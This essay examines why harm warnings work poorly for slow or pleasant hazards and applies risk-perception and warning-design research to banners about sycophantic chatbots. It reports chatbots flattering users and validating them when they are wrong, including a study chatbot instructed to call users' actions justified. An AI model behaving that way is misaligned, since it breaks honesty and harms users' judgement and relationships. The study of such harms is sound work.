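# Why harm warnings fail when an AI system's hazards feel like benefits

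## What a warning has to do, and which harms make that hard

A warning tells people about a harm so that they can avoid it. Manufacturers print warnings on medicines, ladders and cleaning products, and many governments require them on cigarettes. Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades what makes warnings work, and much of their research concerns hazards (things or practices that can cause harm) that lead to an obvious accident, such as a burn or a fall. Legislators are now considering warnings for AI chatbots. A chatbot can harm people by agreeing with them when it should not, and those people may enjoy the experience. It is much less clear whether a warning can protect anyone from this kind of harm.

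### A bleach bottle and a chatbot

A first example is the label that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025) accepted for one of Clorox's bleaches. The front of the bottle reads "DANGER: CORROSIVE". Further text warns of irreversible eye damage and skin burns, tells the user to wear safety glasses and rubber gloves, and forbids mixing the bleach with ammonia products because the mixture gives off irritating gases. The label also says to rinse bleach from an eye for 15 to 20 minutes, taking out contact lenses after the first five. Large buckets also carry a pictogram and a notice that children can fall in and drown.

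Suppose a man leaves a friend out of a weekend trip, the friend is hurt, and the man describes the quarrel to a chatbot. The chatbot replies that he acted reasonably. Above the conversation is a banner that reads "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this banner in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In their study, people discussed real disputes of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. A longer version of the banner added that this behaviour harms relationships and well-being. A plainer one stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The plain version is a disclosure, a message that states a fact about a product without naming a harm.

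According to *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002), an effective warning uses a signal word to catch attention, identifies the hazard, states the consequences of exposure, and explains how to avoid the hazard.

| Part | Bleach label | Longest chatbot banner |
|---|---|---|
| Signal word | "DANGER" | None |
| Hazard | Corrosive liquid | Agreement and validation even when the user is wrong |
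| Consequences | Irreversible eye damage, skin burns | Negative effects on relationships and well-being |
| Instructions | Wear glasses and gloves; do not mix; rinse | None |

A designer could quickly fill two of those gaps by adding a signal word and some advice, such as "ask someone who will disagree with you". Stating the consequences is harder, because the banner's writer has no harm as definite as a burned eye to name. Wogalter and colleagues recommend making consequences explicit ("Severe lung injury can result" rather than "You could be injured"), because explicit consequences are associated with greater perceived danger and stronger intentions to be careful.

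### The steps between a message and an action

The best-known model of how warnings work is the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter developed with colleagues. A source, such as a manufacturer, sends a message through a channel, such as a label or a screen, to a receiver. The receiver then processes the message in stages, which Mayhorn and Wogalter (2010), in *Preface to the Special Issue*, list as switching attention to the warning, keeping it there, comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and possibly behaviour. Failure at one stage can prevent all the later ones. The model comes from research on physical products and workplaces, but *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* applied it to computer security, so it is reasonable to apply it to an on-screen banner.

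**Noticing.** Size, contrast, colour and position all help people notice a warning. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues review, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the file cabinet they were using. A banner fixed above a chat is also easy to notice, at least on the first day.

Repetition can make warnings less effective through habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something they meet again and again. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of habituation over three weeks of ordinary phone use. Each weekday, participants picked apps from an experimental app store, which displayed the permissions each app requested before installing it. The researchers had told them to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos or selling browsing data, and used a quiz to check that they knew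 which four. At the start, participants refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, while those whose warning kept changing its appearance refused 76%.

The participants saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, which is not many, and at the end they still rated their concern about the risky permissions at about 6 out of 7. Some of the decline may be boredom with a daily chore, but boredom would have affected both groups, so the gap between them points to the design of the warning. However, Wogalter and colleagues note in their review that a familiar warning can still remind people of what they already know, even when they pay it little conscious attention.

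**Understanding.** Pictures convey simple, concrete ideas well and abstract ones badly. A drawing of a child tipping head first into a bucket is clear almost without its caption, but it is hard to think of a drawing that would show a friendship weakening because a chatbot kept taking one friend's side.

People have to believe a warning and believe that it applies to them. Whether they believe it depends partly on the source's credibility and partly on their own history. People tend to see less hazard in products they know well, while those who have been injured by a product, or know someone who has, report more caution. Even people who believe a warning can think it is meant for someone else. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants complied more with a warning that included their name. Ibrahim and colleagues see the same problem with chatbots and point to the third-person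 effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. The words "even when you are wrong" seem especially open to this. A man who is sure he was right about the weekend trip can believe the banner and still conclude that it doesn't apply to him.

**Wanting to act.** *Why Warnings Fail* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2004) argues that immediate and certain consequences change behaviour more than delayed and uncertain ones. This would explain why an "out of order" sign works so well and a cigarette warning works less well, even though the cigarette hazard is far greater. This is a trade magazine's reasoning rather than experimental evidence, but it fits the model. An essay on the website Visual Expert adds that people already have a goal when they meet a warning, which may be as vague as wanting to feel good about themselves. For someone nursing a grievance,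 a flattering chatbot serves that goal directly, and heeding the warning banner means giving up that good feeling.

Warnings can also provoke reactance, the resistance people feel when a message seems to threaten their freedom to choose. Theory predicts that people irritated by a message will reject it, and a related theory of fear-based messages predicts the same of people who doubt they can do what the message recommends. In *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?*, Cho, Thrasher and colleagues (2016) tested this with 4,072 adult smokers in Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States, asking how angry, annoyed or irritated the warnings on cigarette packs made them. The more irritated smokers were more likely to avoid the warnings. But they were also more likely to forgo a cigarette because of the warnings, and to have tried to quit by the next survey four months later.

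Cho and colleagues' study of these smokers was observational, so the irritation may not have caused the quitting. They interpret the irritation as a sign of concern about smoking. Other research on the point is inconsistent, which is one reason Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 studies of freedom-threatening language in health messages, with 10,658 participants in total. An audience's annoyance does not prove that a warning has failed.

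Whether people heed a warning can depend entirely on how easy it is to comply. *IE 2001 Product Recall* (2017) describes research in which a sign on a broken, potentially dangerous door had virtually no effect on the people about to use it unless another door was a few feet away. Signs about eye injuries in racquetball increased the use of goggles only where goggles lay right beside the courts. A bleach user can keep gloves under the sink, but it is less obvious what the chatbot user should do. He could stop the conversation or discount the reply, but to discount it by the right amount he would need some idea of what a candid answer would have been.

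### Slow, pleasant and invisible hazards

Some harms make nearly all of these stages harder because of three features. A product can have any one of these features without the others.

A slow harm builds up over many uses. Hearing damage from years of workshop noise is an example. The noise is unpleasant and anyone can hear it, but the worker doesn't go deaf on any particular day. A slow harm lacks an imagined failure, the specific bad event that a person pictures when thinking of a hazard, such as a crash or a poisoning. Its consequences are also delayed, which weakens the motive to act.

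With a pleasant hazard, the harmful feature is also what the user enjoys or values. Speed, for example, makes riding a motorcycle both thrilling and dangerous. Riders can easily picture a crash, but they find the warning hard to obey because it means giving up the speed they enjoy.

People cannot sense an invisible hazard. Carbon monoxide from a faulty heater, for example, has no colour or smell. It is neither slow nor pleasant, and it can kill a sleeping family in one night. People may understand a warning about such a hazard and take it seriously, but still not know when it is time to act. For carbon monoxide, the practical solution is an alarm that detects the gas.

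Tanning combines all three. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, the tan is what the sunbather wants, and the skin damage accumulates over decades. Sunburn is an early and painful signal, but people who tan without burning never receive it.

### Why people use harmful products

A warning that succeeds at every stage still only gives people information, and lack of information is just one reason people use something harmful. For example, Anna smokes without knowing that it causes heart disease. Ben knows and wants to stop, but still smokes after dinner. Carla also knows, and has decided that she enjoys smoking enough to accept the risk.

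Only Anna's problem is ignorance, so information directly addresses only hers. Ben lacks self-control, and treatment or an empty cupboard would probably help him more than another fact. A warning might still help him indirectly, as a reminder at the right moment; some of the smokers Cho and colleagues surveyed said that a pack warning had stopped them just as they were about to smoke. Carla has made a trade, and if she reads the warning and keeps smoking, a health ministry may be disappointed, but the warning has still served its purpose of informing her.

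This complicates the evidence on warnings, because unchanged behaviour can mean that people didn't read the message, read it but could not act on it, or read it and disagreed about what was worth the risk. The categories also overlap, since someone who accepts a risk after badly underestimating it is partly in Anna's position. A woman who mistakes a chatbot's flattery after a quarrel for a fair verdict could learn something from a banner, but one who wants comfort and knows she is being flattered would not.

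### The argument that warnings about flattering AI should fail

Researchers use the term sycophancy for an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm users when this is not warranted. Emotional validation, by contrast, means telling people that their feelings or reactions are understandable or justified, and it can help or harm. "Of course you were hurt" may be both true and kind, and it is compatible with "and you should apologise". Ibrahim and colleagues instructed their chatbot to do both, acknowledging the user's feelings where appropriate and also maintaining that the user had done nothing wrong. Both can feel like support to users, so a warning that lumps them together risks putting people off validation, which often does them good.

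With these terms in place, the case against warnings runs as follows:

1. Warnings work by making people expect a bad outcome.
2. People judge risk largely by what they can picture and by how a thing feels.
3. Pleasant and slow harms offer no such picture, and they feel safe.
4. Sycophantic AI is such a harm.

Therefore warnings about sycophantic AI will do little.

The argument is plausible, but none of its premises is safe as stated. Premise 1 leaves out warnings that work mainly by telling people what to do, such as the rinsing instructions on the bleach bottle. Premise 3 is too strong because riding a motorcycle is pleasant, yet a crash is easy to picture vividly. The argument therefore works only for harms that are both pleasant and slow.

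Premise 4 makes two factual claims, that sycophancy harms users and that they like it. Experiments on users provide evidence about the harm. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a study of whether users like it, in which participants rated an AI with an objective persona lower for respect than a strongly sycophantic one (a mean of 3.66 against 4.47) and were less satisfied with it. But a baseline version did about as well as the sycophantic versions, so the result may reflect a dislike of bluntness more than a liking for flattery.

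The conclusion is also ambiguous. A warning could change what people think of a chatbot, how the chatbot affects their view of a quarrel, or both, so "little" might be true of one effect and false of the other. Both effects need to be tested. When Wogalter and colleagues reviewed the field in 2002, they found that very few warnings in everyday use had ever been tested to see whether they worked. The following sections test the premises against research on how people judge risk, against the record of warnings on products such as tobacco, gambling and social media, and against experiments with chatbots.

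## Harms people can picture and harms they cannot

The argument's second premise is that people judge risk largely by what they can picture and how a thing feels. Research on picturing began with experiments about words.

### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it goes wrong when something other than frequency affects how easily examples come to mind.

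In one test, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But people recall words more easily by their first letter ("kitchen") than by their third ("cake"), and 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters.

People cannot count examples of a one-off event, such as a particular couple's divorce. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people instead try to construct a story leading from the present to the event, and judge the event very unlikely if no reasonable story occurs to them. This part of the paper matters most for slow harms, but they did not test it with an experiment. They offered it as speculation, with illustrations such as the driver who passes an overturned car and for a while thinks an accident more likely. They also quoted research on people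 living on flood plains, who seemed unable to worry about any flood larger than the last one they had seen.

The letter test also leaves open whether people respond to the ease of recall or to the number of examples they find. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes an experiment in which Rothman and Schwarz separated the two. They asked participants to recall either three or eight of their own behaviours that raised their risk of heart disease. Eight behaviours are more evidence of danger than three, but they are harder to think of. Participants with no family history of heart disease felt less vulnerable after recalling eight than after recalling three, so the difficulty of recall seems to have influenced them more than the number of examples.

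### An illness that was hard to imagine

Earlier experiments had shown that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. People who imagined being arrested for a crime became more convinced that it could happen to them. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) examined what happens when an event is hard to imagine.

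Researchers invented a disease, hyposcenia-B, and told students it was spreading on campus. Some students read that it caused low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches, which nearly everyone has had. Others read that it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Within each group, some students only read the description, while others also imagined a three-week case of the disease and wrote down what they thought and felt. All the students then rated how likely they were to catch it.

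Imagining the headaches and muscle aches made the disease seem more likely. Students who tried to imagine the inflamed liver thought the disease was less likely than did students who had only read about it, apparently because they took their difficulty imagining it as a sign that they would not get the disease. *Increasing Perceptions of Disease Vulnerability Through Imagery* (1996) reports a similar experiment with hyposcenia-B and a real disease, AIDS, in which imagining the symptoms again changed how vulnerable students felt.

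Slow harms, such as the harms to relationships and well-being on the longest chatbot banner, are hard to picture, more like the inflamed liver than the headache. If the finding carries over to them, a user who stops and tries to picture the harm could end up less worried than one who skims the banner.

That condition is far from certain. The students knew nothing about hyposcenia-B beyond a short description, so they had little to judge by except how easily they could imagine it. They also gave ratings on a scale rather than doing anything about the disease. Sherman and colleagues cite one experiment that measured behaviour, in which homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. But those homeowners were picturing a benefit, which a chatbot user can do without help.

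### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic and their colleagues published a study of how people judge real hazards. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses judged the overall risk and benefit of 30 activities and technologies, then rated the character of each risk on nine scales. These included whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it kills at once or later, and whether they can think about it calmly or feel dread. The team also surveyed students, members of a community club and professional risk assessors. Researchers call this approach psychometric because it applies psychological measurement to opinions about risk.

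Ratings on many of the scales were correlated. For instance, people tended to rate hazards they considered involuntary as uncontrollable too. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that reduces correlated scales to a few underlying dimensions. Slovic's 1987 review described a larger study, with 81 hazards and 18 scales, in which the scales reduced mainly to two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears the risk. Unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, unobservable, poorly understood and delayed in their effects. Dread predicted much better than unfamiliarity how risky laypeople thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

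Slovic's review also gave the groups' rankings of the original 30 items, with 1 as the riskiest:

| Hazard | League members | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 20 |
| Smoking | 4 | 2 |
| Alcoholic drinks | 6 | 3 |
| X-rays | 22 | 7 |

These rankings don't fit well with the idea that people overlook harms they cannot picture. Radiation from reactors and X-ray machines is invisible, yet the League members ranked the two 21 places apart. Smoking harms people slowly and many smokers enjoy it, but they ranked it fourth. By then Americans had been hearing about lung cancer for well over a decade, so with enough time and publicity, people can evidently learn to regard a slow and pleasant hazard as dangerous.

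*Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a Nieman Reports guide for journalists, says that a risk can be frightening because it is hard to understand, and that the fear gets worse when the risk is invisible.

The main analyses in the psychometric studies used each group's average ratings, so they show more about how hazards differ than about how any one person forms a judgement.

### Radon in the basement

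Radon is a radioactive gas that forms as uranium in rock and soil decays. It seeps into houses through cracks in the foundations, has no colour or smell, and can cause lung cancer after years of exposure. Nobody enjoys radon, but its harm is slow and invisible, and people breathe it where they feel most comfortable. In 1987, experts working for the EPA ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls, the public ranked indoor radon at or near the bottom of a list of 25.

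Parts of New Jersey have high radon levels, but in *Public Response to the Risk from Geological Radon*, Sandman, Weinstein and Klotz (1987) found that apathy was the most common reaction among residents. They surveyed 800 people across the state and collected questionnaires from 141 others who were potentially at risk or had already responded to information about radon.

A year later, in *Optimistic biases in public perceptions of the risk from radon*, the same three researchers compared a random sample of 657 homeowners with 141 who had already tested for the gas (Weinstein, Klotz and Sandman, 1988). Those who had not tested tended to think they were less at risk than their neighbours. They interpreted ambiguous clues about their home's radon level in their own favour. Homeowners who had tested were fairly accurate about the probability of health effects, although people who choose to test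 may have been more realistic from the start.

The comparison with neighbours is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. A few houses with very high radon levels pull up the average, so most houses really are below it. Two other results are harder to explain without bias. People read ambiguous clues favourably, and among those who knew that radon can cause lung cancer, fewer than half, testers included, would say that it would be serious if they themselves suffered health effects from radon. Most people can picture lung cancer, so an inability to picture the harm does not explain the second result.

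Neil Weinstein had already found such optimism about many other hazards. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems* (1982), he asked 100 college students to compare their chances of 45 health and safety problems with those of their peers. For 34 of the problems, the students as a group rated their own chances below average. They were more optimistic about problems they thought they could control or had never experienced. They were also more optimistic about problems they believed show up in childhood, presumably because they had reached college without them. A chatbot user who is confident he can spot flattery and has never noticed it mislead him meets the first two conditions.

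Better information did little to get people to test their homes for radon. *Conventional Wisdom on Risk Communication and Evidence from a Field Experiment* (Johnson and Fisher, 1989) compared several ways of explaining radon risk to homeowners and found none clearly superior. Making testing easier helped more. In a 1998 experiment, Weinstein, Sandman and two colleagues showed videos to homeowners in Columbus, Ohio. Some saw a video of basic facts, some saw one about the high risk in local homes, and others saw one about how easy testing is and received an order form for a kit. Among people who had already decided to test, about 8% ordered a kit after the basic facts, 10% after the video about risk, and about a third after the video about testing with the order form.

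The video about risk still moved many undecided homeowners closer to testing, though few of them went on to order a kit. A message about danger can therefore help people decide while doing almost nothing for those who have already decided but not yet acted.

Some disputed that the public was too calm. The physicist Philip Abelson argued in *Radon Today* that the EPA relied on whatever evidence implied the greatest danger, and that its programme would cost a great deal for trivial benefits. Later studies pooling data from many homes in Europe and North America did link household radon to lung cancer. But most homes have low levels, so many homeowners were roughly right to be relaxed, though they couldn't know that without a test.

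### One gas, two reactions

Many people who ignore the radon in their basement fear nuclear waste, though nobody can sense the radiation from either. A defender of the premise could reply that people associate nuclear waste with images of mushroom clouds and leaking barrels, but have no such images for radon.

A better comparison comes from a few New Jersey towns where builders had put houses on landfill containing radium waste, which gave off radon. It was the same gas in the same sort of living room, but these residents were angry. Peter Sandman, who led the Rutgers research, offered an explanation in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Placing risk between panic and apathy a new industry emerges*. Natural radon, which he called "God's radon", has no villain. In the landfill towns, people could see who was responsible, and they felt that this party had unfairly imposed a risk on them without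 telling them or asking their permission.

Sandman later turned this into a formula, "risk = hazard + outrage". Hazard is how much harm experts expect. Outrage is everything else that upsets people about a risk, such as having it forced on them or having no one they trust in control of it.

The landfill comparison was not a controlled experiment, because the affected towns also had visits from officials, news coverage and worries about house prices. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argue that public concern comes from a hazard interacting with psychological, social and cultural processes, which is why some risks that experts consider minor cause so much alarm. Publicity, which also gives people pictures, may therefore explain some of the reaction that Sandman attributes to blame. Even so, the physical harm was equally hard to imagine in both places,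 so that difficulty cannot account for the difference in reaction.

Sycophancy has something in common with both kinds of radon. A company built the chatbot and earns money from it, so there is someone to blame. But the user opened the app by choice, can close it at any time, and got an answer he liked. On Sandman's account, he has little reason for outrage unless he believes the company flattered him on purpose.

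### Slow harms without an accident

Climate change raises the same problem on a larger scale. In a 2006 article on why global warming did not yet scare people, the psychologist Elke Weber argued that worry does more than calculation to make people protect themselves, and that it comes mostly from experience. A forecast of average temperatures several decades away causes little worry, and at the time few people in rich countries had experienced anything they would blame on the climate. Weber thought vivid, concrete descriptions of the consequences could help, but saw two dangers in relying on them. People can only worry about so much at once, so a new concern may displace an old one. They also tend to take one protective step and then stop.

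A slow process can still produce events that people can picture. In *I Can See Clearly Now*, 840 participants answered questions about several climate-related events. The difference between how easily they could imagine the consequences for themselves and for society depended on the event. The same might be true of sycophancy. A friend who stops returning calls is easier to imagine than "lower well-being".

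Small changes in wording can also make a slow harm feel closer. Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, compared statements about how many people a health hazard affects every day with statements about how many it affects every year. Both describe the present, but across three studies the daily version made the risk seem nearer and more concrete, and it increased people's sense of their own risk and their intention to take precautions. A warning therefore does not always need to describe an accident. The daily version does require a number, however, so a warning about chatbots damaging friendships would need someone to count the cases.

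### From fear to action

A warning that gives people a vivid picture of a harm may make them feel worse without changing what they do. In the experiments reported in *Affect-Laden Imagery and Risk Taking*, participants who imagined the bad consequences of a risk reported more stress and perceived more risk, and their blood pressure changed. But people can relieve stress by avoiding either the hazard or the subject.

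In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain how people respond to frightening messages. According to the model, people first judge whether the threat is serious and applies to them. If not, they ignore the message. If so, they consider whether the recommended action works and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger. If they doubt either, they try to control their fear instead, by denying the threat or refusing to think about it.

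Some people reject a message because it applies to them. *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self* (Sherman, Nelson and Steele, 2000) describes an experiment in which women read an article linking caffeine to breast cancer. The women for whom it was most relevant rejected it more than the others did. Participants were less defensive if they had first done a self-affirmation exercise, which reminds people of what they value in themselves. A warning about flattery may well provoke the same defensiveness, since it implies that the user is wrong about a quarrel and has fallen for a compliment.

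Imagining a danger and imagining how to prevent it can affect people differently. Welbourne, Hartley and colleagues tested this with 314 farmers at a state fair in *Effects of Risk-Focused and Recommendation-Focused Mental Imagery on Occupational Risk Communication* (2008). They rewrote a government safety leaflet about skid steer loaders, small machines for moving earth and other loads. The original described a worker without a seat belt who backed a loader over a wall and died. One new version asked farmers to imagine this happening to them, another asked them to imagine fastening the belt and checking the safety devices, and a third asked them to imagine both. Imagining the accident affected how much at risk farmers felt, while imagining the precautions affected their attitudes towards taking them and their willingness to pass the advice on. The researchers did not check whether the farmers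 later wore seat belts.

On average, frightening messages work. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled earlier studies covering 248 samples and about 27,000 people. They found that fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations compared with messages that aroused less fear or none. The effect was small to moderate, and they found no conditions in which such messages backfired. This counts against the strongest form of Witte's theory, which predicts that fear without a remedy will do harm. But the effect was about twice as large when the message also assured people that they could carry out the recommended action and that it would help. It was also larger for one-time actions than for repeated ones.

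The banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested do poorly on both of those conditions. They give no advice, and a user would have to discount flattery in every conversation, whereas testing for radon takes one kit and a few days.

### What is left of the premise

The premise holds in a narrower form. When people know little else about a hazard, they judge how likely its harm is by how easily they can picture it, so a harm they cannot readily picture seems less likely at first. That impression can change, as the League members' view of smoking shows, and blame can override it, as it did in the landfill towns. Even when people see a harm as likely, they may not act, since they also need something they can do about it.

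So even if users cannot picture the harm, it does not follow that a warning will do little. Some harms from chatbots are also already easy to picture, because newspapers have reported deaths that followed long conversations with them. A reader of those stories may well conclude that chatbots are dangerous for people in crisis, and still see no danger in asking one to settle a disagreement about a weekend trip.

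## How pleasure and safe experience lower perceived risk

The argument's third premise is that pleasant and slow harms feel safe. Suppose a man has asked a chatbot about his quarrels for six months and enjoyed most of the answers. If a warning banner appears today, he might doubt it because he likes the product and nothing bad has happened to him. Neither is good evidence of safety, but psychologists have found that both can affect how risky something seems.

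### Liking a thing and judging it safe

Since the 1978 study of 30 hazards, surveys have repeatedly found that the more beneficial people think something is, the less risky they think it is. Yet across the hazards people live with, actual risk and benefit probably rise together, if anything. Societies tend to ban dangerous things that do nobody any good, so the dangerous things still in use mostly have large benefits.

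Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit depended on whether a person liked the hazard overall. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the reverse. Alhakami and Slovic proposed that the feeling comes first and both judgements follow from it. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, "affect" meaning a feeling that something is good or bad.

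A correlation cannot show which comes first. Someone might weigh the pros and cons carefully and then give the same overall verdict whether asked about risk or benefit. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) describes two experiments that tested the idea further.

In the first study, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides. About half had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. Feelings are quicker than analysis, so if feelings produce the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit, hurrying people should strengthen it. The average correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings of an item was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it, where −1 would be a perfect inverse link. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation went from 0.07 to −0.71.

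The second experiment gave people information about either risks or benefits and measured how their rating of the other changed. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a paragraph about each, and rated them again. For each student, all three paragraphs argued either that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high, or that the benefits were low. The low-risk paragraph on nuclear power described the industry's safety record and federal inspectors but did not mention benefits. Among students who read it, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

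Individual responses were less consistent than these averages. The paragraphs moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23%, and did not change in the rest.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the same paragraphs and a better statistical analysis. They found these average changes in the rating that the paragraph did not discuss:

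| Paragraph | Rating it did not discuss | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |

Three of the four results match the prediction. The exception is the low-benefit paragraph, which did not make the technologies seem riskier.

The high-benefit result is the most relevant to pleasant hazards because people who read only about a technology's advantages came to think it less dangerous. An enjoyable conversation with a chatbot also gives the user evidence of a benefit, so each one could slightly lower the user's estimate of the risk without providing any information about safety. This inference goes beyond the experiments, because participants read paragraphs rather than using a product, and most rated benefits to society rather than their own enjoyment.

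The high-risk result is more encouraging for warnings, because people who read about danger also came to see less benefit. If a banner persuades users that flattery is harmful, it may also make the chatbot less attractive.

### Does the feeling cause the judgement?

Neither the original experiment nor the replication showed that feelings connect ratings of risk and benefit. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case the inverse link comes partly from the wording of the questions. They also cite a 2019 study that did not find the link. Their own data showed a slightly stronger link among participants in a pleasant mood, which fits the idea that people in a good mood rely more on mental shortcuts, but they measured mood rather than changing it.

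Some pleasant things also frighten people. The students in Finucane's study rated cigarettes above 6 out of 7 for risk and below 2 for benefit, although people smoke because they enjoy it. The students were rating the risks and benefits to Australian society as a whole, and many of them presumably did not smoke.

Surfing, roller blades, swimming pools, motorcycles and bicycles were exceptions. None of the five showed a statistically significant inverse link, with or without time pressure, even though they are largely for fun and should show the link clearly if enjoyment lowers perceived risk. Under time pressure, the strongest links were for alcoholic drinks, water fluoridation, chemical plants, eating beef and food preservatives. A surfer can picture drowning, whereas any harm from beef or preservatives would mostly build up out of sight. Perhaps liking a thing affects its perceived risk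 mainly when people have no accident to think of. That would fit the argument about sycophancy, but the pattern was picked out afterwards from groups of fewer than 30 students, and cars also showed a fairly strong link, although car crashes are easy to picture.

### Reading about a risk and living with it

Safe experience can weaken a warning even when people have no strong feelings about the product. Parents who look up a vaccine's side effects read that a few children develop a high fever. A doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated hundreds of children and rarely seen it happen. Researchers distinguish "decisions from description," which are based on stated odds, from "decisions from experience," which are based on a person's own encounters.

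Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared reading the odds with learning them from experience, using 100 students at the Technion in Israel. In one problem, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Half the students read these odds. The others saw two buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what came up, before making one choice that counted for money. Among the students who learned by clicking, 72% took the gamble, compared with 36% of those who read the odds.

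One reason is that students stopped clicking early, after a median of 15 clicks per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. In the problem just described, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than expected went on to take the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Students also gave more weight to recent clicks, which are unlikely to include a rare event. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

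Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that small samples explain the whole difference, and that people are reasoning normally from unrepresentative evidence. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that small samples don't explain all of it. The dispute matters much less for warnings than for theories of choice, because on either account a user who has never noticed a harm will tend to underrate it.

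### When the warning arrives late

The students in Hertwig's study had either a description or experience, but someone who reads a warning after months of use has both. In principle, the order should not matter, because a person who reads that a product has a 1-in-1,000 risk and then uses it safely 50 times has the same information as someone who reads the warning after the 50 safe uses.

*The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) reports five experiments. In the first, participants pressed one of two buttons a hundred times. The safe button always paid 10 cents. The risky button paid 13 cents, but each press carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15 instead. Some participants read a warning with these odds before they started. The rest read it after 50 presses, along with a statement that it had been true from the beginning. The researchers left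 out the few participants who hit the loss, to study only people whose experience had been entirely safe.

In the second half of that experiment, when everyone had read the warning, people warned late pressed the risky button 19% more often than people warned early, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison was also flawed, because people warned early had avoided the risky button and so had seen fewer of its good outcomes.

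The second experiment fixed this by showing everyone what both buttons would have paid each time. People warned late chose the risky button in 80% of the remaining presses, and people warned early in 53%. The third experiment postponed any loss until the end of the session, as happens with many health risks, so nobody could see one during the task. The rates were 71% for people warned late and 46% for people warned early.

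Part of the difference came from habit. People tended to repeat their recent choices, so those who had spent 50 rounds on the risky button kept pressing it. This effect was large right after the late warning but soon faded. People also seemed to give a late warning less weight, which had a more lasting effect. Barron and colleagues estimate that this accounted for 70% to 90% of the difference.

In the fourth experiment, participants watched outcomes during the first half without making choices. The timing of the warning made no significant difference, and even people warned early chose the risky button 77% of the time. Barron and colleagues conclude that an early warning helps when people are making decisions as they read it. If so, a lesson about chatbots given years before a child uses one might do little. But the experiment had 60 participants and could have missed a modest effect. The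 preprint *Better early than never* reports three larger experiments, with 1,037 participants in total, in which descriptions again influenced people more when they came before experience than after it.

Choosing the risky button after a late warning was defensible, since it paid about 11.5 cents a press on average, more than the safe one. But when 50 new participants in the fifth experiment read the full odds for both buttons and decided in advance how to use a hundred presses, they gave only about a quarter of them to the risky button. By that standard, early warnings brought people closer to what they would want when fully informed, though people warned early still took more risk than those who had only read the odds.

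Prescription records show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered a prominent warning on cisapride, a stomach drug linked to several deaths. In a study that Barron and colleagues cite, use then fell by 17% among first-time users and rose by 2% among repeat users. In *To give or not to give* (2010), Miron-Shatz, Barron and colleagues surveyed 218 American parents about an FDA warning against giving cough and cold medicines to children under two. Parents who had experience with older children followed the warning less often. Neither study controlled who had experience, and a patient whom cisapride has helped for a year has a good reason to keep taking it.

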